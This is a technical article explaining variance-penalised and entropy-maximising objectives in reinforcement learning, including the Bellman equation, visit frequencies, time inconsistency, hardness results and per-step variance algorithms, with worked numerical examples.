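# Variance-Penalised and Entropy-Maximising Reinforcement Learning

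## Expected return and two ways to depart from it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error how to act to collect reward, a number it receives after each action. In the standard version, the agent maximises the total reward it can expect. Two early variants change this objective. Variance-penalised reinforcement learning subtracts a term for how widely rewards scatter around their average, so that the agent avoids risk. Entropy-maximising reinforcement learning adds a term for how unpredictable or evenly spread the agent's behaviour is, so that the agent keeps exploring. Each variant changes the objective by only one weighted term, but loses some of the mathematical properties that make the standard problem tractable.

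### The standard problem

The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the agent observes a state, picks an action, receives a reward and lands in a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, treats this as a restriction on the state, which has to include everything about the past that matters for the future. One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is its battery level, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) go and recharge. The reward is 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs out and somebody has to rescue the robot.

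A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, and a history-dependent policy looks at the past as well as at the current state. The return is the total reward of one run. Where a run has no natural end the sum could be infinite, so it is usual to shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

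G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a discounted return of 10. The return is random, since the same policy can have lucky and unlucky runs. The standard objective is the expected return, which is the average return over runs.

An exercise in the same chapter is small enough to solve by hand. The agent goes left or right from a home state, returns on the next step, and then chooses again, forever. Going left gives a reward of 1 on the way out and 0 on the way back, while going right gives 0 on the way out and 2 on the way back. Always going left has return 1/(1 − γ²) and always going right has return 2γ/(1 − γ²), so right is better when γ exceeds 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the two returns are 5.26 and 9.47.

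Summing the series directly is hopeless in larger problems. The way round it starts from the fact that the return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. Since the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, the same recursion holds for averages. Write v(s) for the expected return from state s. Then

v(s) = expected next reward + γ × expected v(next state)

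This is the Bellman equation. For the policy that always goes right, it gives v(home) = 0 + 0.9 v(right) and v(right) = 2 + 0.9 v(home), so the values are 9.47 and 10.53. To find the best policy, we replace the average over the policy's choices on the right-hand side with the maximum over actions. In a finite MDP, the resulting equation has exactly one solution, and any policy that picks a maximising action in every state is optimal. Dynamic programming means solving such recursions, either by working backwards from a last step or by repeating them until the values settle.

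The best action therefore depends only on the current state. Rewards the agent has already earned do not affect the choice, because they add the same constant to every option.

### Visit frequencies

There is a second description of the same problem, and it drops the order of events altogether. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, work with the occupancy measure, or visit frequencies: the expected share of time that a policy spends on each pair of state and action, with later steps counting for less:

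d(s,a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × P(state s and action a at step t)

The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to 1. The expected reward at any one step is the reward of each pair times the probability of that pair. Adding up over steps, and swapping the order of the two sums, gives

expected return = Σ r(s,a) d(s,a) / (1 − γ)

So expected return is, up to a constant factor, the inner product of the rewards and the visit frequencies. In the left-or-right problem with γ = 0.9, the policy that always goes right spends 0.526 of its discounted time at home, earning 0, and 0.474 in the right-hand state, earning 2. The inner product is 0.947, and dividing by 1 − γ = 0.1 gives 9.47 again.

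Not every list of shares is feasible. No share can be negative, and for each state s the books have to balance:

Σₐ d(s,a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′,a′) d(s′,a′)

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the last sum runs over all state-action pairs from which the agent might arrive there. The time spent in a state is the time due to starting there plus the time due to arriving there. These conditions are all linear, so the feasible frequencies form a polytope, a bounded shape with flat faces. Each point in it corresponds to a policy, whose probability of choosing a in s is d(s,a) divided by the total for s. If that total is zero, the agent never visits s, and the policy can choose any action there. In the left-or-right problem, the polytope is a line segment from "always left" to "always right".

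A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners are exactly the frequencies of deterministic policies. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a short proof, which is roughly as follows. Suppose the frequencies of a deterministic policy were a weighted average of two other feasible lists. The policy has zeros at all the actions it does not take, and an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if each of them is zero. Both lists must then belong to policies that take the same actions as the original in every state they reach, so both lists equal the original, which must therefore be a corner. Conversely, every corner is the unique best point for some choice of rewards. For any rewards, some deterministic policy is optimal, so the corner must be the frequencies of a deterministic policy. The result does not depend on discounting.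 *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) uses it for runs of fixed length, and *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves it for long-run averages.

Maximising expected return is thus a linear program, so no mixture of corners beats the best corner, and the agent never needs to randomise. It can randomise without losing return when corners tie, as at γ = 0.5, where every mixture of left and right earns 1.33. If the objective is non-linear, a mixture may beat every corner. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, describe this problem as a non-linear program on the same polytope, to which ordinary dynamic programming no longer applies.

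### A gamble

Expected return is only the mean of the distribution of returns. As *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) points out, two policies with the same expected return can carry very different levels of risk. People will often accept a lower average return for less risk. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns either 11 or 0 with equal probability.

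The gamble has mean 5.5, so an agent that maximises expected return takes it over the certain payment of 5. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 5.5² = 30.25, since both outcomes lie 5.5 away. The certain payment has variance zero. A variance-penalised agent maximises the mean minus λ times the variance. The gamble then scores 5.5 − 30.25λ and the certain payment scores 5, so the agent prefers the certain payment once λ exceeds 0.5/30.25, or about 0.0165.

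The threshold's small size means little by itself, because variance is in squared units of reward. Multiplying all the payments by 100, so that the choice is between 500 for certain and an even chance of 1,100 or nothing, lowers the threshold to 0.000165. A value of λ that makes an agent mildly cautious on one reward scale can make it refuse almost any risk on another.

A variance penalty is only one way to express caution. Economists usually apply a concave utility function to the payoff, which makes each further unit worth less than the one before. In Skalse and Abate's example, most people would take $900,000 for certain over an even chance of $2,000,000. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) lists other alternatives, including the probability that the return exceeds a threshold. Suppose an agent wants to finish with more than 9. If it already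 has 5, the certain 5 gets it there without risk. If it has nothing, only the gamble can get it there. The right choice depends on what happened earlier, even though the options and odds are the same. Skalse and Abate use this intuition to explain why a risk-averse agent may need a history-dependent policy. They also prove that, at usual discount factors, no ordinary reward function reproduces the standard risk-averse utilities.

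### An agent that stops looking

The deterministic policy at the best corner is the right choice for an agent that knows the rewards and transition probabilities. While an agent is still learning them, however, a deterministic policy is a problem because it gives no information about the actions it never takes.

An agent chooses repeatedly between two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 3 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 1.5. The agent tries each once, then always takes the one with the higher average reward so far. Half the time, the second action gives 0 on its only trial. The agent never tries it again, so it gets 0.5 less per step, on average, than it could for the rest of the run. The agent can also abandon the better action after a first reward of 3, because three rewards of 0 in a row would lower the second action's average to 0.75.

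One remedy is to reward the agent for remaining unpredictable, and the usual measure of unpredictability is entropy. For a policy that takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s), *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula

H = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

If one action has probability 1, the entropy is zero. An even split between two actions has entropy ln 2, or 0.693. A split of 90 to 10 has entropy 0.325, which is still nearly half the maximum for two actions. Four equally likely actions have entropy 1.386.

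The entropy-maximising objective adds α times the policy's entropy to the expected reward. In the two-action problem, always taking the better action earns 1.5 per step, while taking it nine times in ten earns 1.45. The second policy has entropy 0.325 and the first has none, so the second scores higher when 0.325α exceeds 0.05, or when α is above about 0.154. The optimal policy is stochastic even for a smaller positive α, because the slope of entropy is infinite at a deterministic policy and a small enough amount of randomness therefore adds more to the score than it loses in reward.

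The same formula can measure how evenly the agent covers its environment if H is computed from the share of time spent in each state instead of the action probabilities. This state entropy can be at its maximum even when the action entropy is zero. For example, an agent that always walks the same way round a ring of four rooms has no randomness in its actions, but in the long run it spends a quarter of its time in each room.

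### Returns or frequencies

An objective can depart from expected return by being non-linear in the distribution of returns or in the visit frequencies, a distinction that does not match the one between caution and exploration. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) describes both families: risk-aware MDPs, whose objective is a risk measure of the return, and general-utility MDPs, whose objective can be any function of the visit frequencies. Expected return belongs to both, because it is the plain average of the return and a linear function of the visit frequencies.

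"Non-linear" can mean two things in the first family. The probability of exceeding a threshold is non-linear in the return but linear in the return distribution, because it is the average of a value that is 1 when the return exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. Variance is non-linear in the distribution itself because it contains the square of the average return.

A task with one state and two steps shows that the families differ. Action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0. The first policy chooses between them with a fair coin flip at each step. The second flips once and repeats the chosen action, and the third flips once and then switches to the other action. All three take A with probability one half at each step, so they have the same visit frequencies and expected return, 1. Any function of the visit frequencies therefore has the same value for all three, but the variance of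 the return is 0.5 for the first policy, 1 for the second (whose return is 0 or 2) and 0 for the third (whose return is always 1).

The distribution of returns also does not determine entropy, which is a function of how often actions or states occur. If both actions give a reward of 1, an agent that always takes A and an agent that picks by coin flip get the same return in every run, but the first has entropy zero and the second has entropy 0.693 nats.

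Two of the three coin-flippers need a memory, and without them the contrast disappears. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of writing down an objective, considering only policies that depend on the current state alone. Two such policies have the same visit frequencies if and only if they produce the same probabilities over whole runs, so any function of one is also a function of the other. The two families of objectives therefore differ only when history-dependent policies are allowed, and risk-averse objectives often require such policies.

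A single objective can also depart from expected return in both ways. In an example from Santos and colleagues, a robot should explore three rooms as evenly as possible, but the passage to the third may wreck it. Each run's score is the entropy of its visits, and a risk measure summarises the scores across runs. Shuttling between the two safe rooms gives the same middling score every time, while trying the passage sometimes gives a better score and sometimes a much worse one. As the weight on risk grows, the preferred policy changes from trying the passage to staying in the safe rooms.

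## Penalising the variance of the total return

The most direct variance penalty applies to the return of a whole run. The agent maximises

E[G] − λ Var[G]

For a given policy, this score takes little more work to compute than the expected return. Finding the policy with the best score is much harder, and that policy sometimes skips reward it could collect without giving up any other reward.

### A recursion for the variance

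Sobel (1982), in *The variance of discounted Markov decision processes*, gave formulae for the variance and higher moments of the discounted return. The variance formula comes from the same one-step split as the Bellman equation, and Xia (2017), in *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, derives it step by step. Fix a policy and write σ²(s) for the variance of G = r + γG′, the return from state s, where G′ is the return from the next state s′. The agent is uncertain about r and s′, and even once it knows them, G′ is still random. The two variances add up:

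σ²(s) = Var[r + γv(s′)] + γ² E[σ²(s′)]

The first term measures how much the agent's forecast of its return varies over one step. The second is the average variance that remains after that step. The discount factor is squared because multiplying a random quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². If a fair coin flip determines whether the agent gets a reward of 0 or 1 at every step, forever, the first term is 0.25. With γ = 0.9, the equation becomes σ² = 0.25 + 0.81σ², so the variance is about 1.32, around an expected return of 5.

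This looks like a Bellman equation, with the first term as the reward and γ² as the discount factor. Policy iteration, the standard algorithm, alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it by switching, at each state, to any action that scores better given what follows. In the standard problem, such a switch never makes another state worse, because a higher value at one state can only raise the values of the states that lead to it. This property is called monotonicity. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth L.A. and Fu, 2018) recounts that Sobel showed his variance equation lacks monotonicity, which rules out policy iteration. Monotonicity fails because the first term contains the expected returns v(s′), which change whenever the policy does.

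A small undiscounted example shows how an improvement step can lower the score from the start state. A fair coin sends the agent either to a state with a reward of 5 or to a state where it must choose between a certain reward of 3 and an even gamble on 4 or 6. Let λ = 3. At the choice, the gamble has mean 5 and variance 1, so it scores 2, while the certain reward scores 3. An improvement step would therefore switch to the certain reward. From the start, however, the gamble gives mean 5 and variance 0.5, for a score of 3.5, while the certain reward gives mean 4 and variance 1, for a score of 1. The switch removes all the variance at the choice but doubles it at the start, because 3 is further than 4 or 6 from the other branch's reward of 5.

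Sobel discussed these obstacles for a slightly different objective, the mean minus λ times the standard deviation. The standard deviation has the same units as the reward, so the choice of λ no longer depends on the reward scale, but the conflict remains. With λ = 3, the scores at the choice are the same as before, and at the start they are 2.88 for the gamble and 1 for the certain payment. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, add that Sobel's expressions are quadratic in the transition probabilities and do not lead to a convex optimisation problem, in which every local optimum would also be global.

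The recursion does work for optimisation when the expected return is fixed. Xia considers only policies whose expected return from each state equals a prescribed value. Within this set, the v(s′) in the first term are constants and the agent can choose its action in each state independently, so policy iteration with discount factor γ² finds the policy with the least variance. For undiscounted problems that end in a goal state, *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem* (Piribauer, Sankur and Baier, 2022) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a memoryless policy with the lowest variance among all policies with the highest expected return. The problem is harder when the agent may give up some expected return to reduce the variance.

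### The declined reward

A two-step example from Mannor and Tsitsiklis shows the difficulty. In its simplest form, the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1, decided by a fair coin. In either case it then moves to the same second state, where it can take or decline a further reward of 1, with no drawback to taking it.

| | Always take | Decline after a first reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total if the first reward is 0 | 1 | 1 |
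| Total if the first reward is 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 1 |
| Variance | 0.25 | 0 |
| Score | 1.5 − 0.25λ | 1 |

The second policy scores higher once λ exceeds 2, even though its total is never higher than the first policy's and is lower by 1 half the time. It is hard to call this caution. The worst total is 1 under both policies, so declining the reward does not protect the agent against a bad outcome.

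The example violates Bellman's principle of optimality, on which dynamic programming rests. Under this principle, the rest of an optimal plan is also optimal for the problem that remains, whatever has happened so far. After a first reward of 1, the remaining choice is between a guaranteed 1 and a guaranteed 0. Neither option has any variance, so an agent starting from this choice would take the 1 at any λ. But the plan that was optimal at the start requires the agent to decline the 1. An agent that recomputes its plan halfway through will therefore abandon the original one. Economists call this conflict time inconsistency.

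The conflict arises because variance measures distance from an average over all runs, including those that did not happen. If the agent takes the second reward after a 1, the mean rises from 1 to 1.5, with the lucky run half a unit above it and the unlucky run half a unit below. The penalty for taking the reward in one branch therefore depends on what the agent would have done in the other. A recursion based only on what can happen from the present state onward cannot capture this dependence.

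The example also shows why the state has to include the running total. The second state is the same whether the first reward was 0 or 1, so an agent that sees only the current state must act the same way in both cases. Its second reward is therefore independent of the first and cannot offset it, which keeps the variance at 0.25 or more. At λ = 4, an agent that doesn't see the running total can score at most 0.5, while one that does scores 1.

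This also happens beyond two-step problems. Piribauer and colleagues study undiscounted tasks with non-negative rewards that always reach a goal, and prove that every such task has a saturation point. Once the total has passed it, an optimal variance-penalised agent must *minimise* the reward it can still expect. In one of their examples, the agent collects 1 for each head in a run of coin flips and stops at the first tail, when it may take one more unit. With λ = 1, the best policy of the form "take the unit if the total is below k" has k = 2. This gives a mean of 1.75 and a variance of 1.19, for a score of 0.56. If the agent always took the unit, the mean and the variance would both be 2 and the score 0.

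Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024), in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, regard this as a conceptual flaw in the objective, since caution should make bad outcomes rarer without discouraging improvements to good ones. The flaw remains under the obvious repair, which is to penalise the semi-variance, a measure that counts only outcomes below the mean. They found, somewhat to their surprise, that for every λ there are tasks in which the optimal agent still has to minimise its further reward after a good start. In the two-step example, the semi-variance of always taking the reward is 0.125, so the agent declines the extra reward only once λ reaches 4. The extra reward is still penalised because it raises the mean, which leaves the unlucky run below the mean.

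Penalising the mean absolute deviation, the average unsquared distance from the mean, works better than penalising the variance. Baier and colleagues prove that with λ up to ½ an optimal agent can always go on maximising reward after a good start, and that ½ is the highest safe value. An extra reward can raise the mean absolute deviation by at most twice as much as it raises the mean, so at λ = ½ the penalty never outweighs the gain. A penalty on outcomes below a fixed threshold also avoids the flaw, because the agent's success does not move the threshold.

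### A limit on variance and a penalty on variance

Mannor and Tsitsiklis constrain the variance instead of penalising it. They ask whether a policy exists whose total return has mean at least m and variance at most c, over a fixed number of steps and without discounting. This problem is not equivalent to the penalised one, although constraints and penalties are often interchangeable in optimisation. The two problems differ even in the kind of policy the agent needs.

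For the constrained question, Mannor and Tsitsiklis rank classes of policy by what each can achieve. The weakest policies use only the time and the current state. Policies that also use the running total can do strictly better, as the two-step example shows when c = 0. Randomisation helps at every level of information. Using the rest of the history helps deterministic policies further but adds nothing for randomised ones, so the best class is randomised policies that depend on the time, the state and the running total.

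Their example of the value of randomisation has a single step. Action *a* gives a reward with mean 0 and variance 0, action *b* gives one with mean 1 and variance 1, and the variance may not exceed ½. A deterministic agent has to pick *a*, so its expected reward is 0. An agent that picks *b* with probability p has mean p and variance 2p − p², which stays within the limit up to p = 0.29. A deterministic agent can get the same effect by choosing *b* only if some irrelevant random event occurred earlier, so the full history can be useful even when nothing in it matters for the future.

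Under a penalty, the same agent has no use for a coin. Action *a* scores 0, action *b* scores 1 − λ, and the mixture scores p − λ(2p − p²), which for p strictly between 0 and 1 is always below the better of the two. Piribauer and colleagues give the general formula. If the agent follows one policy with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, the variance is the weighted average of the two variances plus

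p(1 − p) × (difference between the two means)²

Mixing two policies therefore adds variance whenever their mean returns differ, and the mixture can never score higher than the better policy. Non-linear objectives can require randomisation, but this one does not, because it is convex in the mixing probability. Piribauer and colleagues conclude that some deterministic policy is optimal for the penalised problem, provided that its choices can depend on the reward accumulated so far.

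Therefore, no choice of λ reproduces every solution of the constrained problem. In the one-step example, the penalised agent picks *b* when λ is below 1 and *a* when it is above 1. The mixture with p = 0.29, which is the best policy under the limit, is not optimal for any λ. The same can be true of a deterministic policy. Piribauer and colleagues give an example with four actions, one of which is never optimal under the penalty, although no other single action has both a higher mean and a lower variance.

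### Why the problem is hard

Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that their constrained question is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can answer it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof starts from a version of the subset-sum problem that asks whether a list of positive integers can be split into two groups with the same sum. For example, the list 3, 4, 5, 6 can be split this way because 3 + 6 = 4 + 5, but the list 1, 2, 4, 9 cannot because 9 exceeds the sum of the others. No known algorithm decides this for all lists in time polynomial in the number of digits.

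From any such list r₁, …, rₙ they build an MDP. With probability one half, the run ends at once with a total of 0. Otherwise the agent passes through n states in order, and in the i-th it chooses a reward of either rᵢ or −rᵢ. A policy has zero variance only if every run has the same total. Since half of the runs have total 0, the agent's choices must also add up to 0, which means the numbers given a plus sign must have the same sum as those given a minus sign. For 3, 4, 5, 6, the agent can choose +3, −4, −5, +6. An algorithm that could quickly decide whether a zero-variance policy exists would therefore solve subset sum quickly.

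This proof covers policies that see the running total or the full history, with or without randomisation. For policies that see only the time and the state, the problem is *strongly* NP-hard, meaning it remains hard even if all the numbers involved are small. Here Mannor and Tsitsiklis start from 3SAT, the problem of finding truth values for variables that satisfy a list of clauses, each an "or" of three variables or their negations. The environment picks a clause at random or, sometimes, ends the run with total 0. The agent picks one of the clause's three terms, receives +1 if the variable is not negated and −1 if it is, and moves to a state that belongs to that variable. There it has to choose the opposite reward to bring the total back to 0. This is easy for an agent that remembers its first reward, but an agent without memory has to make the same choice in the variable's state whichever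 clause it came from. If its choices always bring the total back to 0, they give a satisfying assignment.

The theorems cover a finite number of steps, undiscounted rewards and a limit on variance. Prashanth L.A. and Fu summarise them as a result about discounted MDPs, which is looser than what the proofs establish, although Mannor and Tsitsiklis remark in their conclusion that the negative results carry over to infinite horizons. The theorems also do not cover a variance penalty. Piribauer and colleagues study that case, asking whether the best value of E[G] − λ Var[G] reaches a given number in an undiscounted task with a goal state. They prove that this problem is EXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists, whether or not P equals NP. If the task cannot return to a state it has left, the problem is still PSPACE-hard, and therefore NP-hard. Their construction resembles the subset-sum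 one. Half of the runs end at once with a total of T, and when λ is large the agent can score T only if it can force every other run to end with exactly T as well.

### Algorithms that keep the running total

Hardness proofs based on subset sum rely on large numbers. If the rewards are integers of modest size, the running total can take only a limited number of values, a fact Mannor and Tsitsiklis use. With T steps and rewards between −K and K, the total lies between −KT and KT, so there are at most 2KT + 1 totals for each original state. Ten states, 20 steps and rewards between −100 and 100 give about 40,000 pairs of state and total. An algorithm that works through all the pairs is pseudopolynomial, meaning that its running time is polynomial in K but not in the number of digits of K. Recording the same rewards in cents instead of dollars would multiply the number of pairs by about 100.

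On these enlarged states the visit frequencies again form a polytope, and they now determine the distribution of the final total. The mean E[G] and the second moment E[G²] are both linear in the frequencies. With the mean fixed at m, a bound on the variance is a bound on the second moment, so a linear program can check whether some policy has mean exactly m and variance at most c. If the mean may also be larger than m, the squared mean in the variance becomes a variable and the problem is no longer linear. Mannor and Tsitsiklis handle this case by dividing the range of possible means into narrow slices and solving one linear program per slice. This approximates the best trade-off between mean and variance, in time that grows polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. They first round non-integer rewards to a fine grid. They left open whether a pseudopolynomial algorithm can compute the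 trade-off exactly.

A more recent algorithm deals with the penalty directly, over a finite number of steps. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, start from the fact that the mean is the point with the smallest average squared distance to a random quantity:

Var[G] = min over y of E[(G − y)²]

The penalised problem then becomes a maximisation over both the policy and the number y, which they call the pseudo mean:

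max over y, max over policies of E[G − λ(G − y)²]

For a fixed y, the expression inside the brackets depends only on the total of the current run, so ordinary backward dynamic programming works as long as the state includes the running total (in Xia and Yu's version, y minus the rewards so far). The algorithm sets y to the mean total under the current policy, finds the best policy for that y, and repeats until nothing changes. Xia and Yu also confirm that a deterministic policy with access to past rewards is enough.

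They prove that the procedure reaches a local optimum, but the declined-reward problem shows that this optimum can be poor. Let λ = 3 and start with the policy that always takes the reward. Its mean is 1.5, so y = 1.5. Totals of 1 and 2 are equally far from 1.5 and incur the same penalty, so 2 is the better total and the algorithm keeps its initial policy. That policy scores 0.75, while declining after a 1 would score 1. Raising λ does not help, since the two penalties remain equal. At λ = 100 the algorithm would still stop there, with a score of −23.5. At λ = 3, starting with any y below 4/3 leads to the better policy. Since y is a single number, it is easy to try several starting values, though this is not guaranteed to work in larger problems.

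Xia and Yu also give a condition that guarantees the global optimum. States and actions must be continuous and form convex sets, and both the next state and the reward must be linear in the current state and action. Portfolio selection over several periods meets this condition, and there the method reproduces the solution that Li and Ng derived in 2000 by a technique specific to that problem. In their numerical example, an investor with wealth 1 divides it over four periods between a safe asset that returns 4% and three risky ones, with λ = 2. From five starting values between 2 and 20, the algorithm always arrives at a mean of 10.1. The mean is this high because the investor can borrow and sell short without limit. The algorithm also found the global optimum in a queueing problem, but only local optima in an inventory problem. Compared with the linear programs of 2011, the method adds a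 practical way to improve a penalised policy step by step in a general finite-horizon MDP. It still has to keep track of the running total, and the worst cases remain as hard as before.

### The case for variance

Despite these defects, variance is still widely used, partly because people understand it. Investors have weighed expected return against variance since Harry Markowitz's work on portfolios in 1952. Prashanth L.A. and Fu compare a limit on variance with exponential utility, a rival criterion with a single parameter that sets the degree of risk aversion. They argue that the limit has a more intuitive meaning in many applications. In traffic control, for example, it restricts how much delays may vary, and an engineer can set it from experience.

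In some tasks, a surplus is also a defect. Mannor and Tsitsiklis mention a process that deposits material on a surface, where the manufacturer wants a thick layer but also wants all the components to be alike. After an unusually heavy first coat, a lighter second coat is the right choice. Piribauer and colleagues give the example of an energy grid, where surplus power is hard to store. In a decision with only one stage, such as buying a portfolio and holding it for a year, the agent has no later reward to turn down.

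A limit on the variance is easier to set by intuition than a penalty, however. An engineer who can name a tolerable spread of delays has no similar sense of what λ should be, which depends on the units of the reward. With a limit, though, the best policy may have to randomise.

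## Penalising the variance of the reward at each step

Much of the difficulty with return variance comes from the running total of rewards, which the agent must track as part of its state. Penalising the variance of individual rewards removes this need. Filar, Kallenberg and Lee (1989) named this family of problems in *Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes*, where they penalise variability "in the stream of rewards". The objective is still non-linear, but it depends only on the visit frequencies.

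### A quadratic function

Pick one step of a run at random, according to the visit frequencies d(s,a), and call the reward at that step R. Its mean is m = Σ r(s,a) d(s,a). The per-step variance is the mean of the squared reward minus the square of the mean:

Var[R] = Σ r(s,a)² d(s,a) − m²

The agent maximises m − λ Var[R], which in terms of the frequencies is

Σ [r(s,a) − λ r(s,a)²] d(s,a) + λ [Σ r(s,a) d(s,a)]²

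The first sum is linear, like expected return, so this problem differs from the standard one only in the squared term. If the reward is random even given the state and action, r and r² stand for their averages for that state and action.

The same formula covers average reward, where d is the long-run share of time, and discounted reward, where m is 1 − γ times the expected return. *A unified algorithm framework for mean-variance optimization in discounted Markov decision processes* (Ma, Ma and Xia, 2022) shows that the discounted objective approaches the average one as γ approaches 1. It calls the 1989 programs convex, while Xia and Yu call them non-convex. Both labels make sense. The function is convex, but maximising it is a non-convex problem because it can have separate peaks at different corners of the polytope.

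Discounting also allows variability to be defined by each reward's deviation from the expected reward at its own time step, instead of from m. A reward that alternates predictably between 0 and 2 then has no variability. This penalty contains a separate square (E[rₜ])² for each step. In general it is not a quadratic function of the discounted frequencies, because they combine all the steps before any squaring.

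Filar and colleagues analysed one of their discounted cases with a "Cartesian product of two independent MDPs", which can express such squares. Two copies of the MDP run under the same policy, each with its own randomness, and the reward for the pair is the product of their rewards. Because the copies are independent, the expected product at step t is E[rₜ] × E[rₜ], the square in the penalty. The sum of squares is then linear in the visit frequencies of the pair. But an MDP with 100 states has 10,000 pairs of states, and the pair cannot be optimised as an ordinary MDP, because both copies must follow the same policy and the action in each copy cannot depend on the other's state.

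### One coin or many

Three processes pay 0 half the time and 2 half the time, so all have a per-step variance of 1. Over ten steps, their totals behave very differently:

| Process | Per-step variance | Variance of the ten-step total |
|---|---|---|
| One coin toss fixes every reward at 0 or at 2 | 1 | 100 |
| A new coin toss decides each reward | 1 | 10 |
| Rewards alternate between 0 and 2 | 1 | 0 |

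The single coin gives a total of 0 or 20, each 10 away from the mean. The alternating process always gives a total of 10, because it has as many 2s as 0s. The per-step variance is the same for both processes, as is any other function of the visit frequencies.

*Trading Performance for Stability in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2013) splits the long-run per-step variance into the variance of the average reward between runs and the variance of rewards around their own run's average. For a broad class of policies, the two add up to the total. All the variance is between runs in the single-coin example and within runs in the alternation example. In the paper's example of a video stream, 6 megabits arrive every third second and nothing arrives in between. Every run averages 2 megabits per second, so there is no variance between runs. The variance within each run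 is 8, which the viewer sees as stuttering.

### Deterministic policies and mixtures

Kawai and Katoh (1987), in *Variance Constrained Markov Decision Process*, consider a machine that passes through two stages of wear before it fails. The reward is 13 for a period of normal operation, 3 for a period of planned replacement, and 0 for a period of replacement after a failure. If the owner always waits for the machine to fail, replacement takes one period in seven, and the reward per period has mean 11.14 and variance 20.7. Replacing the machine at the second stage of wear avoids failures but takes one period in five, which gives mean 11 and variance 16. Replacing it at the first stage gives a lower mean and a higher variance.

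Under a penalty, waiting for the failure is better when λ is below about 0.030, and planned replacement is better above that. At the threshold both policies score 10.513, and a mixture of the two scores slightly less. This is because the squared term makes the penalised objective either straight or upward-curving along any straight line through the polytope, so it is highest at one of the ends. Some corner is therefore optimal, and corners are the frequencies of deterministic policies. The optimal deterministic policy needs only the current state here, although it may need the running total when the penalty is on return variance.

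White (1988), in *Mean, Variance, and Probabilistic Criteria in Finite Markov Decision Processes*, points out that this preference conflicts with expected utility theory, even though both lead to deterministic choices. Under that theory, an agent that is indifferent between two policies must also be indifferent between either of them and a mixture of the two. The owner at the threshold is indifferent between the two policies but prefers either one to a mixture, although in this example the mixture is worse by less than 0.0002.

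If the variance is limited rather than penalised, the owner may need the mixture. Suppose the variance may not exceed 18. Waiting for the failure exceeds this limit, while planned replacement keeps the variance lower than necessary. The best policy keeps a machine at the second stage of wear running with probability 0.51 in each period, which gives a variance of 18 and a mean of 11.06.

Kawai and Katoh prove that a mixture of at most two deterministic policies is enough, provided that each deterministic policy settles into a single recurring set of states. They find the mixture by penalising the squared reward and raising the penalty's weight from zero, solving ordinary MDPs along the way. If any policy can meet the variance limit, the variance of the resulting policy eventually falls to the limit or below. If the first policy in the sequence already meets the limit, no mixing is needed.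 Otherwise, the solution mixes the last policy above the limit with the next one. If the agent can end up permanently in different parts of the environment, it may also need memory, and Brázdil and colleagues show that two memory states are enough.

Limits on per-step variance are also easier to compute with, because the states need no running total. With the mean fixed, the variance is linear in the frequencies, as it was for the total return. Sobel's *Mean-Variance Tradeoffs in an Undiscounted MDP* (1994) obtains the best trade-offs by adding one constraint to the linear program for average reward. Brázdil and colleagues give a polynomial-time approximation for the general long-run problem.

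The contrast with return variance is sharpest when the variance limit is zero. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that finding a policy whose total reward has zero variance is NP-hard, because rewards of different sizes may cancel in complicated ways. Zero per-step variance requires every reward to be the same in the long run, so an algorithm can take each possible reward in turn and check whether the agent can reach a set of states where it can collect that reward forever.

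### Ordinary MDPs indexed by one number

The penalty is difficult to optimise directly because it depends on each reward's distance from m, and m depends on what the agent does everywhere else. White describes an early version, by Filar and Lee in 1985, that avoids this difficulty by penalising each reward's distance from the highest average any policy can achieve. That number is the same for every policy, so the penalty becomes part of the reward and the problem stays linear.

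The identity behind Xia and Yu's algorithm for the total return provides such a benchmark for the variance itself, and it takes only a few lines to derive. For any number y, split R − y into (R − m) + (m − y). Squaring gives a cross term, 2(m − y)(R − m), whose average is zero because R − m averages to zero. What remains is

E[(R − y)²] = Var[R] + (m − y)²

The right-hand side is smallest when y = m, and there it equals the variance. Therefore

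Var[R] = min over y of E[(R − y)²]

As with the total return, the penalised problem becomes

max over y, max over policies of E[R − λ(R − y)²]

For a fixed y, this is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λ(r − y)², which dynamic programming can solve. The version for the total return required the running total, but here the squared term contains only the reward of one step. The reduction to an ordinary MDP also gives a short second proof that a deterministic policy is optimal, because it holds at the best y and an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic solution.

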